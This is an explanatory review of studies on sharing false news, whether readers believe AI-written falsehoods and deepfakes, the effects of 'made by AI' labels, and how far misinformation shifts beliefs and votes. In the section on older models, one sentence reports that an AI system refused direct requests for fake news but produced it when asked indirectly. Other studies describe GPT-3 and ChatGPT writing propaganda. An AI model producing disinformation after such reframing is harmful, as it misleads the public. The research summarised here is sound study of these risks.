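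To change people's feelings, the researchers had them play a game with a fictional player presented as a member of the other party. The researchers told participants that this player had given them $8 in each of two rounds, or nothing in either, and that their party was one of the reasons. Half the participants then judged the accuracy of one headline, which served as the reminder. Finally, all participants rated how likely they would be to share a set of true and false headlines, on a six-point scale.

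The generous partner made people feel warmer towards the other party. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties' supporters shrank by 4.7 points, enough to undo about seven years of its growth in the US. But they were no less willing to share false news. Their willingness rose by an estimated 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.28, so even the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.05 points. Participants were about one point more willing to share headlines that suited their party than those that didn't, whether the headlines were true or false.

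This is good evidence that a small improvement in people's feelings towards the other party's supporters doesn't make them share less false news. It is weaker evidence about large improvements, because the game changed feelings by only 0.15 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment, a longer version of the game changed them by about three times as many points.

The accuracy reminder increased the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.14 points. About half of the increase came from more willingness to share true headlines and half from less willingness to share false ones. This supports the inattention account only weakly, because the result was no longer significant when Calianos and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. They also found no effect in the broader sample they had originally planned to use, which included people who don't share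 political news.

The reminder seemed to work best for people with a low "need for chaos", a measure of the wish to see the political system destroyed. Their discernment in sharing rose by 0.32 points, while people with a high score showed no improvement. A reminder about accuracy can only help people who would rather not spread falsehoods. But this difference is also not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

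### Comparing ways to reduce false sharing

In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures in one experiment during the 2022 US midterm campaign. They showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to share one of them. If participants said yes, the survey took them to Twitter, where they could confirm the retweet.

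Before this choice, the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group went straight to the choice, and another had to click an extra time to share. A third saw a warning to think carefully because a lot of false news was circulating. The fourth group learned that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had checked the two false tweets, and got a link to its findings. The last group first had to rate the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets.

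The table applies the reported effects to the sharing rates in the group with no intervention, treating effects that Guriev and colleagues describe as absent as zero:

| Before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False share of tweets shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% | 48% |
| Extra click | 24% | 30% | 45% |
| Warning about false news | 17% | 38% | 30% |
| Offer of a fact-check | 14% | 22% | 39% |
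| Rating the tweets | 14% | 30% | 32% |

The fact-check and the rating task reduced false sharing slightly more than the warning did, but only the warning increased the sharing of true tweets. Offering a fact-check made people less willing to share true tweets. The warning therefore produced the best mix of true and false tweets shared, and Guriev and colleagues rank it as the most effective measure.

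The increase in sharing of true tweets may be partly due to the experiment's design. Participants could share only one tweet, so someone who decided against a false tweet could pick a true one instead. In the warning group, sharing of false tweets fell by 11.5 points and sharing of true tweets rose by 8.1, which suggests that many people made this switch. On the real Twitter, a user who decides against sharing a false story isn't offered a true one to share instead.

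To explain these effects, Guriev and colleagues model the value of sharing a tweet as depending on how true it seems (*V*), how well it fits the sharer's politics (*P*) and the combination of the two. In a simple form, this is

Value of sharing = *bV* + *cP* + *dVP*

The first term reflects concern for one's reputation, since followers who know that a story is false will think less of the person who shared it. The second reflects the wish to persuade others or to show loyalty to one's party. The sign of *d* helps to separate these two partisan motives. A story persuades better if it is likely to be true, which would make *d* positive. But sharing a doubtful story shows loyalty more clearly, because people have little other reason to share it, which would make *d* negative. Guriev and colleagues estimate that all three coefficients are positive, so persuading others seems to matter more than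 showing loyalty.

People preferred to share tweets they thought were true, but the interventions reduced false sharing without changing many minds about which tweets were true. An intervention could change what people believed about a tweet, make them care more about their reputation, or make sharing more of a nuisance. Changes in belief explained almost none of the effects, even in the group offered a fact-check. The interventions worked through reputation and nuisance. The warning raised concern for reputation the most and added little nuisance.

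Thaler, by contrast, found that people lie more when they are paid to seem truthful. The results probably differ because the audiences differ in what they know. In Guriev and colleagues' model, some followers can recognise a false story, so sharing one is risky. Thaler's receivers could judge a message only by their own beliefs and wishes, so senders could gain credibility by telling them what they wanted to hear. Concern for reputation should therefore encourage honesty on topics where followers are well informed, and may encourage pandering where they are not.

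### Whether people share what they say they would

Most of this research relies on what people say they would share. Their answers may predict their behaviour poorly, because they may not know their own habits or may want to look responsible. People who never post about politics can only guess what they would share.

Calianos and colleagues cite two comparisons of survey answers with real behaviour on Twitter. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand found that the content people say they would share more is also shared more on the site. Arechar and colleagues found that people who say they are more willing to share false news are more likely to do so.

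These findings support using surveys to compare headlines or people, but not to predict how much people will share. Suppose people share one story for every ten they say they would share. The stories would rank the same in the survey and on Twitter. But if a reminder cut stated sharing from 30% to 20%, real sharing might fall only from 3% to 2%.

Evidence from a related field is less encouraging. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked people in 2022 whether they would donate their social media data to researchers in various hypothetical situations. Nine months later, they invited the same people to donate it. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in behaviour. The characteristics that predicted willingness also differed from those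 that predicted donation.

The link between stated willingness and behavior is probably stronger for news, because retweeting a headline is a smaller decision than handing over personal data, and nine months is a long gap. But the mismatch in predictors is a reason for caution about studies that use stated willingness to work out what kind of person spreads false news.

Researchers can avoid the problem by recording what people do. *Who shares fake news on social media*, a study of false claims about vaccines and infertility in sub-Saharan Africa, asked people whether they wanted to share an article on Facebook and recorded whether they clicked a button to share it. The study divided those who clicked into accidental sharers, who believed the article, and deliberate sharers, who had detected that it was false. This distinction is needed to measure how much false sharing comes from misperception.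 But the study counted anyone who rated the article's truth at 2 or below, on a scale from 0 to 4, as having detected the falsehood. Someone who shared the article but chose the midpoint because they were unsure would count as a deliberate sharer, which could make deliberate sharing look more common than it is.

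## Whether AI-generated false news is believed more

The false items in the experiments described so far mostly came from hoaxers, partisan websites or the researchers themselves. A language model, which is an AI system that writes text in response to an instruction called a prompt, can produce such items in seconds. Public debate about this tends to mix up three questions:

- Can readers tell that AI wrote an item?
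- Do they believe an AI-written falsehood more than a human-written one?
- Does AI make it harder for them to tell true news from false?

People can believe false news more when AI writes it and still be better at telling true news from false. Suppose they believe 60% of true items and 20% of false ones when humans write them, and 75% and 30% when AI does. They believe more of AI's false items, but their discernment, the gap between belief in true and false items, is also higher with AI text (45 points, compared with 40). Both results could hold even if people can't tell which items AI wrote.

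### Recognising AI text

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) concluded in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that people in 2019 were already largely unable to distinguish AI text from human text. They compared a *New York Times* story about North Korea with stories that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written from prompts of one or two sentences. They tested three sizes of the model, with 125 people per version in the first round (appendix). Readers noticed grammatical and factual errors but still took the stories to be authentic (Brookings, *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*).

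Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and much shorter texts. They collected true and false tweets by real users on eleven topics, such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and had GPT-3 write others. The 697 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries, judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. Their average scores imply these answers:

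| Tweet | Called true | Called AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 72% | 33% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a Twitter user | 8% | 40% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 40% |

Participants could not tell tweets written by GPT-3 from tweets written by people, and suspected AI equally often in both cases. They were somewhat more likely to suspect AI when a tweet was false, whoever had written it. They seemed to realise by the end how hard the task was, because their confidence in recognising AI text fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale before they had seen their results.

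People also struggle to recognize AI-generated text in Japanese, according to *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, which covers text from seven language models. Software that measures writing style does much better.

Readers who can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a claim can still compare it with what they know, so failing to recognise AI text doesn't by itself leave them misinformed. Spitale's participants rejected about nine in ten of GPT-3's false claims without knowing where they came from.

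### The same falsehood by a person and by a model

Participants in Spitale's study believed 11% of the false tweets written by GPT-3 and 8% of those written by people. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it may not be due to the writing, because the two sets made different claims and the researchers used only the GPT-3 tweets that matched their requests. When they asked for a false tweet, GPT-3 produced one 80 times out of 102.

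A cleaner comparison keeps the claim the same. In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write articles making the same points. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico. The 8,221 American participants said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, several of which were false or debatable:

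| What participants had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that actually made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three such articles on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda without human review, and about as persuasive when a person either discarded the two articles that missed the point or improved the prompts. The last row overstates what a propagandist could achieve. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best GPT-3 articles, so some probably scored well by chance, and they didn't select the original propaganda this way.

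*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a real website with Russian ties. The 880 Americans in the study considered the site equally credible whether they read an article from before or after it began using GPT-3.

### False stories in Spain and the UK

Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, tested ChatGPT in two languages in June 2023. They chose three false stories in circulation: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the British government had changed its citizen registry to match a dictionary's new definitions of "man" and "woman", and that the COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type. Human writers and ChatGPT each wrote eight short articles on each story in each country. The articles supported the story, opposed it or were neutral. Some of the supporting and opposing articles had a clickbait headline or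 a "toxic" phrase attacking a group.

The 801 participants in Spain and 800 in the UK each read one article on each story and rated how much they believed it. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another. Song and colleagues report that authorship had no significant effect on belief, but the topic and the reader's political ideology did.

Their detailed results are less clear-cut. They refer to all the articles as fake news, but an article headed "The COVID-19 vaccine does not alter blood type" is correct. The table separates articles that supported the false stories from those that opposed them, using averages implied by the paper's statistical model:

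| False story | Supporting, human | Supporting, ChatGPT | Opposing, human | Opposing, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.55 | 3.95 | 4.77 | 5.05 |
| Man and woman | 4.38 | 4.75 | 4.51 | 4.66 |
| Vaccine | 3.23 | 3.41 | 3.79 | 5.12 |

ChatGPT's version has the higher average in every pair. Among articles that supported the false story, its lead averages about 0.3 points. In a second model in the paper, its lead is 0.35 points for articles without toxic phrases (p < 0.001) and about twice that for articles with them. The claim of no difference fits the neutral articles best. It also seems to be based on an estimate of 0.04 points, which applies only to neutral articles about electric cars because of how the first model is set up.

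ChatGPT may therefore have had a small advantage in this experiment. But each country had only 48 articles, so a few dull ones by human writers could account for the gap. The analysis doesn't allow for the chance that other articles by the same writers would have scored differently.

Readers' politics made a bigger difference. People on the far left rated the articles 1.69 points higher than people in the centre did, and people on the far right rated them 0.92 points higher. Those with extreme views therefore trusted the articles more in general. Because the figures combine articles that supported the false stories with articles that opposed them, they don't show whether these people preferred falsehoods that suited their side, or whether ChatGPT appealed more to one side.

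The earlier experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of party. Kreps and colleagues found that partisanship affected how credible people thought a story was. Goldstein and colleagues found no substantial differences by party in how much either kind of propaganda changed people's answers. But most of their articles were about Syria, Iran or drone strikes, and American partisans have less at stake in those subjects than in a story about their own candidate.

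### Discernment when AI writes the news

An AI that makes false claims more believable may also make true ones more believable. In Spitale's experiment, belief in true tweets was 12 percentage points higher when GPT-3 wrote them than when humans did, and belief in false tweets was 3 points higher. People were therefore better at telling true from false among GPT-3's tweets, with a gap in belief of 73 points compared with 64 for human tweets. The sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the same averages, was also higher for GPT-3's tweets (2.22 compared with 1.99).

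This probably does not hold everywhere. Spitale and colleagues had GPT-3 write both accurate and false tweets, and participants may have found them clearer than tweets written by people. If liars use AI and honest reporters don't, AI will improve only the false news.

The Spanish and British data are inconclusive. Readers believed articles opposing the false stories more than articles supporting them, by 0.64 points when humans wrote the articles and 0.91 points when ChatGPT did. But the larger gap for ChatGPT comes entirely from its articles defending the vaccine. On the other two stories, the gap was slightly smaller for ChatGPT than for humans.

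*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Kreps and colleagues found that readers considered AI-generated news at least as credible as human-written articles. This result is more troubling for discernment because the human-written story was real reporting and the AI stories were fabricated. But the comparison relied on a single story about North Korea, and few participants would have known much about the events in it.

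Local knowledge doesn't always help people detect AI-generated false news. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) compared South Africans with people from elsewhere on news about South Africa. The South Africans were better at recognising true stories but worse at recognising AI-generated false ones. They tended to judge the content against what they knew, while the others paid more attention to structure and style. The study presents this as preliminary evidence that cultural familiarity affects detection. The same pattern would appear if South Africans were more willing to believe news about their own country, which would be a difference in response bias rather than discernment.

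### A paid test with AI on both sides

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi describes an experiment at Luiss University in Rome in which AI wrote falsehoods and later helped readers judge the news. The 76 participants classified 30 short news items, shown without sources, as true or false. The experiment had three phases, each with seven true items and three false ones.

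The first phase used false items written by people, which had circulated in public before fact-checks refuted them. The second used false items written by ChatGPT with a model from the GPT-4 family, but participants didn't know an AI had written them. ChatGPT also wrote the false items in the third phase, where each item came with a line stating the probability that it was true according to an AI. The probability came from Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, but participants didn't know which AI had produced it or how accurate it was.

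Participants received €3 for taking part and €5 for each correct answer on three items, one drawn at random from each phase. Each correct answer was therefore worth 50 cents on average, far more than in the American tests by Thaler or Assenza and colleagues.

The items concerned immigration, the economy, the EU and NATO, and LGBT rights. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 on each issue, and Manghi recorded which end of the scale each item would support if it were true. This makes it possible to estimate how much ideology added to the error rate:

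| | Human-written falsehoods | AI-written falsehoods | AI-written falsehoods, with AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items judged correctly | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| False items believed | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| True items doubted | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| Errors added by ideology, in percentage points | 6.3 | 1.3 | 15.2 |

The last row compares a reader at the midpoint of the scale with a reader who has the strongest possible view and sees either welcome false news or unwelcome true news.

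Participants did not believe AI-generated false news more than false news written by humans, but the estimate is imprecise because each person saw only three false items per phase. The data are compatible with people believing the AI-generated items anywhere from about 11 percentage points less to 7 points more. The false items also made different claims in each phase.

Ideology mattered in the first phase, when humans wrote the falsehoods. It seemed to matter less in the second, when AI wrote them, but that drop could easily be chance. When the AI scores appeared, the effect of ideology was more than twice as large as in the first phase (p = 0.022). Participants also doubted more true items than in the second phase, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Manghi suggests that the scores made people warier of news in general, and that people directed this wariness at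 truths they disliked.

The experiment can't establish that the scores were responsible. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and each phase used a separate pool of only 16 items. LGBT rights, the topic on which participants' opinions varied most, accounted for 36% of the items in the last phase and 7% in the one before. The result held with controls for topic, but the stories in the last phase may still have been unusually divisive.

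It is also unclear how much participants used the scores. They made only slightly fewer mistakes when Grok was more confident in the right answer, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Their error rate was 26 percentage points higher when the score was between 35% and 65% than when it was closer to 0% or 100%. They may have ignored the middling scores, or the stories that were hard for Grok to classify may have been hard for people too. With controls for the type of item, the gap shrinks to 16 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

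A larger experiment, with 1,000 participants, had more hopeful results for AI assistance. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) report in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* that showing people AI credibility scores significantly moderated partisan bias in their judgements of political news, and that the scores had more influence than likes and shares. Inaccurate scores could therefore mislead people more than likes and shares do.

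### Fake video and images

A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or audio recording that makes a real person seem to say or do something they didn't. A deepfake might fool more people than a written report of the same invented event, because viewers seem to see the event for themselves.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this by presenting the same invented scandals about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren as deepfake videos, audio recordings and written headlines. Each format convinced nearly half of the American participants. Participants' party affected whether they believed the scandals, as it does with ordinary false news, but the effect was no larger for video than for the other formats.

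Video can even help people spot a fabrication. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh and colleagues asked people to tell real political speeches from invented ones. People did better with sound and pictures than with a transcript alone, because they could judge how the politician spoke as well as the words. That advantage depends on flaws in the fakes, so better technology could remove it. In the study, deepfakes with good computer-generated voices were harder to detect than the same ones with voice actors.

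*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which warning people about deepfakes made them more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because they couldn't tell which was which.

### What "made by AI" labels do

A correct label lets readers recognise AI-generated content, but it does not show whether the content is true. The EU and China have adopted rules that require such labels, so it matters whether readers understand this.

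*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested an AI label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not affect support for it or concern about misinformation in general.

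The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among participants who had first read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism, compared with 0.24 points among the rest. Some of the distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity with AI. If so, it should have faded since 2024 as more people have used AI.

Wang and colleagues used a single article, so they couldn't measure discernment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could, because they varied both the truth of the claim and the origin of the picture. They showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans social media posts, each with a caption and an image. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Compared with having no labels, labels had these effects:

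| Post | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Lower |
| True claim, AI image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Higher |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim might be true. Participants rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% of the time) than when it didn't (82.1%). But the labels' side effects outweighed this benefit, and average d′ fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them (p = 0.046). That drop is small and only just significant, but it gives no support to the idea that labels help people tell true from false.

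Outside the experiment, where false claims make up a smaller share of posts, labels could cause more mistaken doubts for each mistaken belief they prevent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labelled posts make false claims, and that the label lowers belief by 3 percentage points whether a claim is true or false. The label would prevent 3 mistaken beliefs and cause 27 mistaken doubts.

Labelling text as AI-generated has had mixed results. In an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, discussed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, a label made people more sceptical of headlines even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. More precise labels might help, since readers have less reason to doubt a story labelled "AI corrected the spelling" than one labelled "AI wrote this story". In another study from the same review, Li and Yang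 found that labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy.

Neither of the two main label experiments reports results by party, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided posts with a clear political slant. We therefore don't know whether partisans would heed a label on a false story that suits them, or mainly use labels as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome true stories.

### What results from older models leave unknown

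The models in these text experiments are far weaker than those in use in late 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the GPT-3 articles in Goldstein's experiment date from 2021. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT and the GPT-4 models in the Luiss experiment are also several generations old.

The finding that readers can't recognise AI text should still hold, since newer models are unlikely to write less like people. The finding that they believe AI's falsehoods about as much as human ones is less secure. Better grammar would probably change little, because readers already accepted GPT-3's. But a stronger model might invent more plausible events, with fewer of the factual slips that GPT-2's readers noticed. It could also write hundreds of versions of a story for a propagandist to choose from, whereas Goldstein and colleagues had three. Safeguards might counter this. In the South African study, the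 system refused direct requests for fake news but produced it when asked indirectly.

Some recent work uses newer AI text, but not always with human readers. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), AI models answering as various kinds of people rated 2,000 AI-written false claims. The models rated claims as less believable when they also rated them as more likely to be AI-written (a correlation of −0.78). This resembles how people react to labels, but the models may only be reproducing a common assumption about how people react.

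In a direct test, a person and a current AI model would each write up the same true and false claims, half favouring each party, and every reader would rate a random selection without being told who wrote each item. Comparing the cumulative distributions of the ratings would show whether AI makes falsehoods more believable across the whole scale or only to a few credulous readers. Comparing concordant with discordant items would show whether AI widens the gap between parties. The most direct evidence on that question so far comes from the Luiss experiment, which had 76 participants.

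## Whether false content changes public belief

Headline experiments measure whether people believe a story that a researcher shows them. For false news to change an election, people must also come across it in daily life, go on believing it, think differently about a party or policy as a result, and then vote differently. Suppose a false story about a candidate reaches 10% of a million voters, and a tenth of those who see it believe it. If a third of these people still believe it on election day, and 5% of those change their vote because of it, the story changes about 170 votes. These figures are invented, but a headline experiment measures only the second, the share of people who believe the story after seeing it. The other three could be ten times smaller without changing the experiment's result.

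People can also change their minds about a policy without believing anything false, for example after reading an accurate but one-sided argument. An experiment that measures such persuasion doesn't show whether anyone came to believe a false claim.

### How many people see false news

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed estimates of exposure. Most researchers count visits or links to websites known for publishing false content:

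| What researchers measured | Share from untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|
| Political links seen on Twitter during the 2016 US campaign | 6.7% |
| Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1% to 4.4% |
| Americans' media use, including television | 0.1% |

The shares differ partly because they are calculated from different totals. People spend most of their time online on things other than news, and many get their news from television.

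These averages overstate what a typical person sees, because a few people account for most of the exposure. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. The average person in that 1% therefore saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average person in the other 99%.

The best-known influence campaign of that election was run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake accounts. Facebook reported that the agency's posts had reached as many as 126 million Americans. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and researchers found no association between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or voting behaviour. This comparison could miss a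 very small effect, but it does not support the idea that the campaign swayed large numbers of voters.

Shares and comments are a poor measure of exposure to fake news. On Facebook, fake news sites drew 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. BuzzFeed's engagement figures for the 2016 election therefore probably overstated how much of what people read was false.

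The exposure estimates count every article on an untrustworthy site as false, which makes exposure look too high, and ignore false stories on reputable sites, which makes it look too low. Researchers also see little of what people read in phone apps, and most of the data come from the US and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more false content elsewhere, partly because platforms do less to remove it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours that Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the US.

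### What a false article changes

For *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (2020), Guess, Lockett and colleagues surveyed three national samples of Americans during and after the 2018 midterm campaign. With permission, they also recorded which websites participants had visited in the previous one to three weeks. They then compared people who had visited at least one untrustworthy site with people who had not, allowing for differences such as party and education.

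In two of the surveys, the researchers also randomly assigned participants to read a false article favouring Democrats, one favouring Republicans or a neutral article. In the autumn survey, one false article said that the financier George Soros was sponsoring a migrant caravan from Central America. The other suggested that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, had played a role in the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

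| Outcome | People who visited untrustworthy sites | People assigned a false article |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Believed more falsehoods that favoured Republicans and fewer that favoured Democrats | Believed the article's main claim more |
| Feelings towards the parties | More polarised | No measurable change |
| Views of the media | More negative | No measurable change |
| Intention to vote | No clear difference | Higher |

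The experiment gives good evidence that reading a false article makes people believe its claim more. The browsing data can't show cause and effect. People who already distrust the media may seek out dubious sites, which would explain why visitors had a worse opinion of the media but participants who read a false article did not. One article may also be too little to change people's feelings, even if months of such reading would.

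The increase in intention to vote is harder to interpret. It was about the same whichever party the article favoured, so it gave neither side an advantage, and Guess and colleagues think it was probably short-lived. It was also the only effect they found apart from the effect on belief in the claims, so it could be due to chance.

The Kushner article convinced Democrats more than Republicans, while the Soros article raised belief by similar amounts in both parties. The Soros rumour had already received wide coverage, so many participants may have made up their minds before reading the article.

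The experiment may understate the effect of false articles, because a programming error put every participant through a short media literacy exercise in the first round of the survey. But regular visitors to sites that publish false articles might react less than people who had never seen such a site.

### Repetition and outlandish claims

People who see false news often see the same claims repeatedly, and repetition makes a statement seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed college students lists of 60 plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time, and their average truth rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. Ratings of statements shown only once stayed about the same across sessions.

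The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Knowing the facts doesn't fully protect them from this mistake. Nyhan describes an experiment in which students were more likely to call "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" true if they had seen it before. Repetition did not measurably increase belief in statements as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square", though the increase may have been too small for the scale to detect.

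*Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for deepfakes in eight countries, including the US, China and Indonesia. The 8,070 participants saw viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise, according to Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it*. Participants who had already seen a deepfake were more likely to believe it, whether or not its subject was political.

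This is weaker evidence than Hasher's because the researchers didn't control who had already seen each deepfake. People who spend more time on social media may be more likely to have seen a deepfake and more likely to believe it. Participants may also misremember what they have seen. Some of Allcott and Gentzkow's participants said they remembered headlines that had never circulated, and a person who finds a deepfake convincing may wrongly think they have seen it before.

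Falsehoods can also make other falsehoods more believable. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments in which Reed Orchinik and colleagues tested this with nearly 5,500 Americans. Some participants saw headlines of which 58% to 80% were implausible or false. In one experiment, participants rated 60 headlines from a pool of 300 that the researchers had invented, at three levels of implausibility. Another used real headlines that Snopes had checked. In two more, participants read a long list of real headlines, as they might in a news feed, before judging a short list.

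In all five experiments, people who had seen outlandish claims were more likely to believe unrelated, more ambiguous falsehoods. This held for both liberals and conservatives. A dubious story about a politician's taxes may seem reasonable next to the claim that COVID-19 spike proteins will make all men infertile.

But plausible true headlines also seemed truer to people who had seen many outlandish ones. This suggests that people became more inclined to answer "true" in general, more than that they became worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The share of outlandish headlines was also far higher than the share of untrustworthy sites in most people's reading, so the effect is most relevant to the small group who read a lot of such material.

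The result seems to conflict with evidence that seeing many falsehoods makes people more sceptical of news in general. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on how believable the falsehoods are. Blatant falsehoods may make other news seem sensible by comparison, whereas people who learn that a convincing story was false have a reason to doubt other plausible stories.

### From false beliefs to attitudes and votes

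Some false beliefs last for years. In a December 2016 poll that Nyhan cites, 36% of Americans said Barack Obama was born in Kenya, long after journalists had debunked the claim. Yet Budak and colleagues cite research in which a message's effects on attitudes and beliefs faded quickly. The claims that last are probably those politicians and news outlets keep repeating.

Even a lasting false belief may not affect how someone votes. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan and colleagues showed people a fact-check of Trump's claims about crime. The fact-check made their beliefs more accurate but had no measurable effect on their support for Trump. In seven other studies, telling people the true number of immigrants did little to change their views on immigration policy. People may hold a political view first and adopt the false belief to justify it, in which case correcting the belief would not change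 the view.

Correcting a false belief may not undo all of its effects. A false story about crime might turn someone against a candidate, and the dislike could remain after the person learns that the story was wrong. But facts do sometimes change opinions. In one experiment, learning who pays the estate tax increased support for it, especially among conservatives and lower-income Republicans. Presumably, they had supported it less because they were mistaken about who pays it.

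A false claim can also affect policy without changing any votes, if politicians fear that it will. Within two weeks of Sarah Palin's "death panel" post, 86% of Americans had heard of the claim and about 30% believed it. Congress then dropped a plan for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to pay for voluntary conversations with doctors about end-of-life care. The plan had previously had bipartisan support. But Nyhan points out that nobody can observe how the debate would have gone without the claim, and that opponents might have promoted a different falsehood instead.

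### The dispute over scale

Budak and colleagues conclude that public debate exaggerates how much false and extremist content people see, how far recommendation algorithms are to blame for that exposure, and how far social media is to blame for problems such as polarisation. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people given chronological feeds for three months saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the usual algorithmic feed, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review with Budak, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people very rarely visit YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

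Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reply in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that misinformation is common enough to matter when defined reasonably broadly, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour. One of them, Sander van der Linden, argues in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that the definition should include misleading content that contains some truth, such as facts presented out of context.

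The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined survey experiments on 18,725 people with machine learning to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The total effect of a story depends on both its reach and its persuasiveness:

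Total effect = number of views × effect per view

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines, such as an accurate report that a healthy young person had died after vaccination. But far more people saw the unflagged stories, so those had 46 times as much impact in total, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

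An accurate report of a death can put people off vaccination even though it is not false news and they believe nothing untrue about that death. Their mistake is concluding that such deaths are common. The result therefore supports Ecker and colleagues if misleading content counts as misinformation, and Budak and colleagues if only false content does. Duncan Watts is an author of both the vaccine study and the review that reports low exposure, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles imply.

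Both sides also worry about false claims by politicians. Jennifer Allen and David Rand note in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* that removing every fake news link from Facebook would not have stopped Trump from making false statements in debates watched by tens of millions of people. Studies of untrustworthy websites do not measure this exposure.

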